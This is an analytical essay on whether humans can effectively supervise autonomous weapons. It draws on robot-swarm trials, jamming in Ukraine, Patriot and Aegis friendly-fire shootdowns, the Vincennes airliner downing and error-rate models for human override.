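*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In a 2021 exercise for a US military research programme, held at an army training site, two trained commanders took shifts directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from physical measurements and a model of visual demands, and it classified only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders chose and adjusted plays, like a quarterback in American football. They did not steer individual vehicles.

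The exercise shows that one person can direct a hundred robots, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could catch their recognition errors. The organisers marked hostile fighters, civilians and other objects with printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily, so a robot did not have to decide whether an unusual vehicle was a tank or an ambulance. According to ZME Science, overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, rather than from the number of robots. If so, the commander's workload would be heaviest in an unfamiliar situation, even if the swarm stayed the same size.

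Sudden changes in the number of drones can also reduce an operator's accuracy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of one that vanished. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but participants did worse after an increase of eight than when the number stayed the same. Only 18 participants saw the larger jumps, and spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target. Still, a mass attack would produce much larger jumps.

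People who review a decision-support system's recommendations have a similar problem. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. Ten people on duty at all times could spend more than eight minutes on each, but a single reviewer would have less time per target than the cargo drone's operator had. The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts may approve recommendations they cannot properly evaluate.

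### When jamming cuts the link

Olsen and Goodrich compare a slow communications link to neglect, since in both cases the robot has to manage without guidance. An enemy can prolong this neglect for as long as it can jam the link. The fan-out formula cannot represent an operator who has lost the link and supervises no systems, because its result is always at least one.

A remote operator usually receives video from a drone and sends commands back by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which can prevent the operator from seeing a mistake or from sending the command to stop it. Hills and buildings can also block the signals. The robots in Adams and colleagues' exercise needed a clear line of sight to a base station, and they occasionally lost contact. A loitering weapon loses height as it dives, so its link may well fail during the 15 seconds when the operator needs it.

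The air base is less exposed to jamming because a cable can connect the console to the launcher. Jamming could still prevent the operator from radioing the cargo drone's crew, which would remove a source of independent information.

When the link fails, a drone takes its fallback action. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, its supervisor goes from on the loop to out of the loop, although the drone's software has not changed. The threat of jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone.

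Most of this autonomy has been limited. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is rare and that drones mainly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and guide themselves in the last part of an attack. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that large-scale use of machine vision has meant locking onto a target that an operator has already chosen. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă (2026) that people still decide whether to attack. But an operator cannot withdraw approval after the link drops. If smoke then makes the drone lose its target vehicle and lock onto another one nearby, nobody can correct it.

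According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones in a 2024 test cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him: "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video". Piloted drones later flew over the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

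If his account is right, the operators had no time to intervene after launch, and this was by design rather than because of jamming. Flying without a constant link was already fairly common in Ukraine, as Small Wars Journal notes, but letting the drones choose whom to attack was new. The later flight could show what the drones had hit, but not whether they had recognised it correctly or had just attacked whatever they found. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in describing his drones as effective. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires a person only at the last step.

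A Russian drone attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians at a petrol station, left more physical evidence. Meduza reports that the drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. They concluded that people had sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to select its exact target there. These findings come from one side in the war, although Times reporters examined the wreckage of two similar drones.

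The drone seems to have failed at flying rather than recognition. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but it is much less clear that a pilot would have saved anyone, since the operators had sent the drone to a petrol station.

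Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is also testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. People can still set limits on such weapons before launch, for example on where they fly, but cannot correct a mistake afterwards. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that when jamming cuts off a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Its developers then cannot find out which unfamiliar objects it mistook for targets, so the next version may make the same mistake.

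## What does the record of automated air defence show?

Air defence offers the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. When a battery shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can usually question the crew and examine the wreckage, which is rarely possible with a drone lost behind enemy lines. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within about ten days, and the crews did not prevent either loss. But the record does not show that more human control is always safer, because in the deadliest accident involving American automated air defences, in 1988, a Navy crew misread largely correct data and shot down an airliner.

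### Seventy years of written rules

Air defence became automated early because attackers were fast and missiles were expensive. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how gun crews once fired large numbers of shells at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. In the mid-1950s, the threat from long-range bombers led armies to adopt missiles, which cost too much to fire in large numbers. Commanders then had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one or two missiles at each bomber, without hitting their own fighters. Computers gradually took over parts of this work. The American system Missile Minder could recommend which unit should fire at which target, or generate the commands itself. Patriot, which the US Army fielded in 1984, put some of the decision logic into the weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, it fired at Iraqi Scud ballistic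 missiles in automatic mode while operators monitored it.

These systems follow rules that engineers wrote, not rules learned from data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the rules in Aegis, the Navy's ship-based counterpart to Patriot, which the crew can switch on in sets called doctrines. One doctrine labels a track friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Another removes tracks that match a preset description of clutter, such as bad weather. A third, Auto-Special, fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless someone halts it.

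If engineers find that a rule like this is wrong, they can work out from it which aircraft are affected and warn the crews. Developers of a learned classifier can measure its errors on test data, but they have no such rule to read and can't list every object it will mislabel. Patriot's error rate also doesn't predict that of a learned classifier, which might be much better or much worse at telling an aircraft from a missile.

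The operator's position is similar whether or not the software uses machine learning. An operator sees a label that is usually right, has little time to judge it and may not know how the system produced it. Findings about crews, their training and their displays are therefore the most likely to apply to learned systems.

### The British Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and would therefore have threatened the battery. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence.

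Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have helped prevent the mistake. But *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the IFF performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The developers did not correct this, and the Army did not include it in operator training. So when Patriot labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, which meant the crew were under attack, their training gave them no particular reason to doubt the label.

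Accounts differ on how long they had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while a British inquiry quoted by Ding gives about a minute. The two accounts may measure from different moments. The cargo drone's operator needed 64 seconds to check the flight schedule and stop the launch, which is slightly longer than even the British figure.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since the second shootdown happened in automatic mode. If so, the Patriot crew was in the loop, and requiring their approval did not prevent the shootdown.

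### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley (2017) describes how they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This put a person back in the loop without changing the software.

A little over a week later, a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but his batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director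 either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The crew fired at a false ballistic missile track. As the interceptor approached the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. His 2007 report simply describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, but the later account explains that checking the labels on aircraft might not have helped, because the crew had fired at a different track.

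The standby arrangement failed because the order to prepare the launchers also released them to fire. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person knows they are approving a launch.

Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

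The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further such mistakes, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

Of the 11 engagements American Patriot units made in the campaign, nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate, and the standard 95% confidence interval, which assumes they were independent, runs from about 2% to 52%. The 18% is also a share of engagements, and the risk to any one friendly flight was far lower.

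Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents. The third happened two days after the Tornado shootdown, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, so the incident is weak evidence of how well crews supervised the Patriot system.

### Why the crews did not catch the errors

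In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. Vane worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

The team traced the problem to what researchers call undisciplined automation, in which designers automate functions without properly considering the effect on human performance. Patriot's designers expected operators to handle whatever the software could not. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. In particular, they assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors in classifying tracks, but nobody verified this in testing.

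The crews also lacked expertise. Training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews believed they were ready for combat because they were good at the drills. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units had learned to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

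Better training might not have been enough. Hawley argues that people are very poor at monitoring a system for long periods and then intervening at the right moment, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The automation bias experiments support his claim that monitoring is difficult, but they provide less evidence about how far expertise could help.

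Hawley had a stake in this explanation. He had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. A case study of two accidents also can't separate the effects of poor design, poor training and too little time. But Hawley gave his warning before the accidents, so he did not simply fit it to the outcome.

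Testers already knew about some of Patriot's faults, but the Army had not passed on what they knew. To the crew that fired at the Tornado, the error may have been as unfamiliar as a completely new one. The accident is therefore weak grounds for expecting crews to do even worse with faults nobody has seen before. It also gives little evidence about how a crew would perform if it knew where its system tended to fail.

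### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over each engagement and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army revised the software and tried out a larger command post, similar to the control room of an Aegis cruiser, where more people could help decide whether to fire. Until then, two people in a van had run each battery's engagements.

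The first results were poor. The crews chosen to test the new software and command post finished their training without reaching the required performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley adds that these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

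By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

Similar incidents continued in tests of later software. Hawley reports that they occurred particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen or trained for. This is the most direct evidence in the Patriot record on unfamiliar situations, although it is one expert's summary and not a measured error rate. It suggests that practising the Tornado error prepares a crew to avoid repeating it, but perhaps not to identify a type of aircraft they have never encountered, such as a cargo drone.

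### Aegis and the opposite mistake

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things automatically, but the services have used them very differently. They conclude that Army policies favoured the system's decisions, while Navy policies favoured human ones.

| | Patriot in the Army, around 2003 | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
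| Automatic firing | Available; official guidance made it the default | Available; training and doctrine prefer human decisions |
| Identifying a track | Two people in a van ran each battery's engagements | Several qualified officers and sailors take part, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail, and emphasis on the crew's responsibility |

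A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily slower to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it tells the crew to assume the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, even an attentive crew could shoot down a friendly cargo drone with a broken transponder.

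The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988. On 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and flew towards the ship. The crew identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

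The crew was under extreme stress. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, much longer than in the Tornado case, but the crew still did not recognise its error. The Navy and Congress suggested that the crew had expected an attack and misread the evidence to fit that expectation.

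Ding gives more weight to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To tell, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience on similar ships had argued unsuccessfully for a climb-or-descent indicator.

Aegis may also have caused confusion by changing the airliner's track number. In a reconstruction that Ding describes, the Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. The computer then switched it to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about 4474, they would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft's descent. This would explain why several people wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. The reconstruction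 remains unproven, and the crew may instead have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

Aegis gave correct data, but its design may still have been at fault. The Vincennes also fell short of the expert human control that the Navy wanted. According to a Newsweek investigation cited by Ding, one key officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Hawley's concerns about expertise and the design of the operator's job therefore also apply to Aegis.

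In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, the cruiser's crew misidentified the jet as a threat when it was returning from a mission and preparing to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier presumably expected the jet back, so there should have been independent information about its flight, much like the cargo drone's schedule.

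The Gettysburg shootdown is further evidence that Aegis crews can mistake harmless aircraft for threats. We can't tell from the misidentification alone whether the crew trusted the system too much, ignored it or received bad data, so we can't conclude from it whether the Navy's approach reduces automation bias. We also can't tell from a handful of accidents whether the Patriot or Aegis approach is safer overall, especially since the crews faced different threats in different wars.

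### Was software acquisition at fault?

Ding thinks that explanations focused on crews miss earlier causes in how the Pentagon bought software. It usually used a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process leads to confusing displays, leaves some weaknesses undiscovered and makes it hard to fix the ones that testers find.

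The Aegis display fits this explanation well. The engineer who wanted the altitude indicator recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also found that tests of Aegis were unrealistic, partly because crews could predict roughly when and where the mock attacks would come. The auditors did their interviews before the Vincennes accident, so hindsight did not shape the answers.

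Patriot's history also supports Ding's argument. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed Patriot's IFF despite the earlier warnings. A worse failure to act on a known fault came in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error grew as the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system that long without restarting it. Better-informed crews could have restarted it more often, but an operator watching the screen would have had little chance of noticing the error.

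Ding's acquisition explanation largely overlaps with Hawley's. Hawley also criticises the waterfall process, and Ding cites him at length. They differ most on what more capable crews could achieve. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk in 2003, because they had so little time and information. This is persuasive for the Tornado if the crew had only seconds, but less so for the F/A-18, because a director who understood the automatic mode could have avoided giving the order.

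Ding's evidence is also limited, because the waterfall process was standard for military software and must have produced many systems that had no such accidents. Ding contrasts it with the development of an Air Force planning tool, whose developers worked closely with its users and which performed well in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But scheduling flights for 17 days is very different from identifying targets, so the tool's success is little evidence that the same approach would make weapons safer.

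Involving operators earlier would probably help most with displays and with conditions they already know about. An operator at the air base could tell developers that supply flights arrive at night, or ask for the flight schedule on the console. Ding acknowledges that even well-consulted operators may not foresee every situation. For a learned system, operators would also need a say in choosing the training data, since gaps in the data can be as hard to fix late as a bad requirement.

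### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not name the weapon.

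New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* said it was generally accepted that a Kuwaiti Patriot had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es, and treated the incident as a warning about AI. But by 3 March, people familiar with the case had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

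The physical evidence also points to a fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes footage that appears to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hitting an F-15E at close range, and damage that suggests an air-to-air missile. Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (May 2026), which covers a list compiled by the Congressional Research Service, attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The service works from public sources, so its list is not an independent investigation.

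In December, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, in Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. That is compatible with the best-supported explanation, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, because fighters that patrol a country's airspace are part of its air defences. No published finding blames automation, so the incident does not belong with the Patriot shootdowns as a failure to supervise an automated weapon.

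The Kuwait case is more useful for showing that people also misidentify aircraft when no ground battery's software has labelled them. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply should then identify the other aircraft by sight. If the footage shows what it appears to, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to do that, unlike the Patriot crews in 2003.

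## Would a human override do better than the machine in a new situation?

People can misidentify aircraft on their own, as the losses over Kuwait suggest, so an override is useful only if the person giving it is right often enough. That is most likely when the person has information the machine lacks, and much less likely when both rely on the same ambiguous information.

Supporters of human override argue that learned systems become unreliable when a situation differs from their training data, and that people can use general knowledge to reason about situations they have never met. They conclude that a person should have the last word when something new happens.

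Project Maven's results in the snow support the first premise. For the second, Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of a soldier who dismisses a radio order to attack friendly forces as an enemy trick. Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons could not pick up subtle cues in people's behavior.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. The operator also needs facts about the case at hand, and has to leave the machine alone when it is right. Someone who reasons better than the machine could still make things worse by intervening too often.

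### Santoro's white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, challenges the second premise in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In his example, soldiers know little about a threat except that intelligence has linked it to a white van. When one appears, they have to rely on cues such as how it moves and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide soldiers, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, soldiers are relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue may distort.

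He says that the objection from novelty also applies to human operators, because a case too new for a model trained on extensive operational data is also too new for a hurried operator with no more information. He would therefore have people decide before deployment how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of harming civilians. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, rather than second-guess individual targets.

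Santoro's conclusion is persuasive when a tired operator is watching the same video as the software, but it holds only for situations that are new to both the machine and the person. Some situations are new only to the machine. A tank in the snow was new to Maven's models in 2022 but familiar to anyone who had seen tanks in winter. The cargo drone is new to the air base's classifier, but the logistics office knows exactly what it is.

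His argument about cues has a similar gap. After the first cargo drone arrives, engineers can and should connect the flight schedule to the software. Before that, they would have had to guess that it would matter. An operator can use whatever information turns up, including a phone call from someone the designers never thought of.

Santoro also thinks that rules set in advance matter most in new situations, but this depends on the rule. A ban on firing into a certain air corridor works no matter how badly the classifier performs. A rule to fire when confidence exceeds 85% strikes the intended balance between firing wrongly and failing to fire only on data like those the engineers used to choose the threshold. The Air Force program that was 90% confident but right about 25% of the time could have passed that threshold repeatedly.

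Watching for systematic failure is more promising. Suppose a system normally engages the wrong object 2% of the time, but does so 40% of the time in unfamiliar conditions. A rule that halts it after two wrong engagements in its first ten would stop it about 95% of the time in unfamiliar conditions and less than 2% of the time in normal ones. The operator would not have to judge any target before the system fired. However, the rule can't prevent the first two errors, so it wouldn't save the first cargo drone, and it works only if somebody finds out that they were errors.

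### Reports that agree and reports that never arrive

Several reports are better than one only if they don't share the same mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

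The three reports may not have been independent, because soldiers who expect the enemy nearby are more likely to interpret movement as hostile. If each of three sources is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. That figure can rise to 20% if the first report determines what the other two sources believe they see.

Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions, but he still opposes letting a machine decide. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires a person to infer intent. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. His own experience is poor evidence that people make such judgements well, since he got it wrong despite having elite troops, air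 support and good communications. It does support his suggestion that a machine could check the person's judgement.

Mistakes like his are common. CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that analyses US military operations, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties. These figures don't give a human error rate, because they leave out the decisions that people got right. They also can't show whether a machine would have done better in the same cases.

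Sometimes the right information did not reach the person who needed it. In February 2010, US forces in Uruzgan province were expecting an attack, and a Predator drone followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for more than three hours. CNA reports that imagery analysts told the drone's crew that children were present, but the ground team responsible for the decision never learned this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. When the pilots saw people running away in bright clothing typical of women's dress in Afghanistan, they stopped and reported possible civilian casualties. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots were right to stop, but they saw the clothing only after they had fired.

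CNA also provides evidence for Santoro's view that people should exercise judgement earlier. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like before an operation. They also positioned snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and air strikes. They caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to the mission, and CNA gives much of the credit to having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. But the planners were studying a particular place shortly before an operation, and a software designer working years earlier doesn't have that information.

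### The absurd and the ambiguous

People have an advantage when a machine's output makes no sense. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box fooled the detector, but a human guard would probably have noticed a box moving across open ground. Scharre points out that a soldier who receives his own base's coordinates as a target can also see that something is wrong. Neither needs special knowledge about the target, because the error conflicts with things nearly everyone knows.

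The white van is harder because both explanations are plausible. The same was true of a case CNA describes from Kunar province in May 2011. US soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four people apparently digging on a nearby ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. They were children gathering grass for their animals. They carried metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to hold the grass. The US attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

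In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes two other US strikes in Afghanistan to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians. She writes that operators in both cases took ambiguous information as evidence that their targets were legitimate.

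People can also notice something odd and then explain it away. Near Basra in 2003, the pilots of two American A-10 aircraft saw orange on some vehicles and thought it might be a panel marking them as friendly. They checked with an independent source, their controller, as a good supervisor should, but the controller wrongly replied that no friendly forces were nearby. According to CNA, the pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier.

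*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* uses uncertainty to decide which engagements could suit a machine. It compares the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the target was fixed, with the 1994 shooting down of two American helicopters by American fighters over northern Iraq, where the potential threat was moving and unknown. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the second case. The paper concludes that autonomous weapons cannot yet handle such uncertain engagements. That supports keeping machines out of them, but it is a weak reason to expect people to correct a machine's mistakes, since people made the mistakes in both cases.

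Labeling the cargo drone an "attack drone" is not absurd either, so an operator who hasn't seen the flight schedule has little reason to doubt the label.

### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Suppose the machine makes the wrong decision on 40 of 100 unfamiliar tracks, and a person working alone is wrong on 30. If the person always makes the final decision, 30 errors remain, whether or not the two get the same tracks wrong.

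The overlap between the person's errors and the machine's matters when the person intervenes only in some cases. If the person's 30 errors all fall among the machine's 40, then 30 errors will remain even if the person always knows when to intervene. With the same perfect timing, the total could fall to 12 if the errors are independent, and to zero if the two never err on the same case.

Some machine errors are very different from human ones. For example, neural networks have labeled random noise with near certainty. People also make mistakes that a classifier would not. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* reports a case in which a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly forces.

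These differences leave room for a person to help, but the overlap is likely to grow once the person sees the machine's answer, as it did in the nursing experiment.

### When an override prevents more errors than it causes

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its correct actions that the person wrongly stops. An override reduces the number of errors if

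e × c > (1 − e) × w

The left side is the share of all actions that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person changes from correct to wrong. The table shows the result for 1,000 actions in three hypothetical cases.

| e | c | w | Errors corrected | Correct actions stopped | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 3% | 10 | 29 | 19 more errors |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 fewer errors |
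| 40% | 20% | 20% | 80 | 120 | 40 more errors |

In the first case, the person corrects half of the machine's errors and rarely stops its correct actions, but does net harm because the machine is nearly always right. In the second, the person stops a much larger share of correct actions but does net good because the machine is so often wrong. In the third, the person catches too few errors to make up for the correct actions they stop. A correction rate of 20% is plausible, since students in the simulated flying task resisted only about 35% of the computer's false instructions.

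Rearranging the condition gives the error rate above which an override helps:

e > w / (c + w)

This is about 6% for the person in the first case, 29% in the second and 50% in the third. A poor supervisor therefore helps only when the machine is very unreliable.

The same operator usually handles both familiar and unfamiliar tracks. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and the first row of the table applies to the familiar tracks and the second to the unfamiliar ones, the override causes about 19 extra errors on the familiar tracks and prevents about one on the unfamiliar tracks. To do more good than harm, the operator would have to avoid overriding the machine on nearly all the familiar tracks, which requires knowing which ones they are. A novelty detector could help, but it would miss some of the unfamiliar tracks.

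The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If firing at a friendly aircraft is K times as bad as wrongly stopping a shot, the left side becomes K × e × c. In the first case, the override is worthwhile if K is greater than about 3. A commander might well accept a K that high for a slow drone when there is time for a second shot. For a missile approaching a crowded ship, wrongly stopping the interceptor could be the worse mistake, which would make K less than 1.

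### One error repeated across many copies

Average error rates also don't show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once. Scharre argues that autonomous weapons carry a special operational risk because identical systems are likely to share a flaw. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it, which depends on factors such as its warhead, ammunition, range and speed of fire, and on how long people take to respond. Armed forces also have to consider the combined damage potential of every copy in use.

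He compares weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the operator has in mind. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but can hit only one radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had used them all. If all three used the same faulty software, the HARM would have the least opportunity to find a wrong target, and the drone could hit the most wrong targets. If the drone instead asked for approval before each attack, its operator could refuse further attacks after the first mistake.

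Suppose 100 air-defence batteries each have a 1% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft on a given day. If their errors are independent, they will make one such error a day on average, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. If the same rare condition triggers a shared flaw in all of them, the average is still one a day, but all 100 will fire at friendly aircraft on one day in a hundred.

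Scharre thinks that human variety is a safeguard, because thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of people working separately, but less so of operators who have had the same training and see the same label. The Army had taught Patriot crews in general, not just the two that shot down friendly jets, to trust their system.

His argument does not require the operator to catch the first error. He acknowledges that people failed to prevent the Patriot shootdowns, but says they then stopped the system from causing more. Suppose 40 bases with the same software each expect a cargo drone one morning. The drones arrive six minutes apart, and the first base shoots its drone down. If operators take half an hour to recognise the mistake and halt the other systems, about five more drones may be destroyed, but the remaining 34 will be safe. If all 40 arrive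 at the same moment, halting the systems afterwards saves none.

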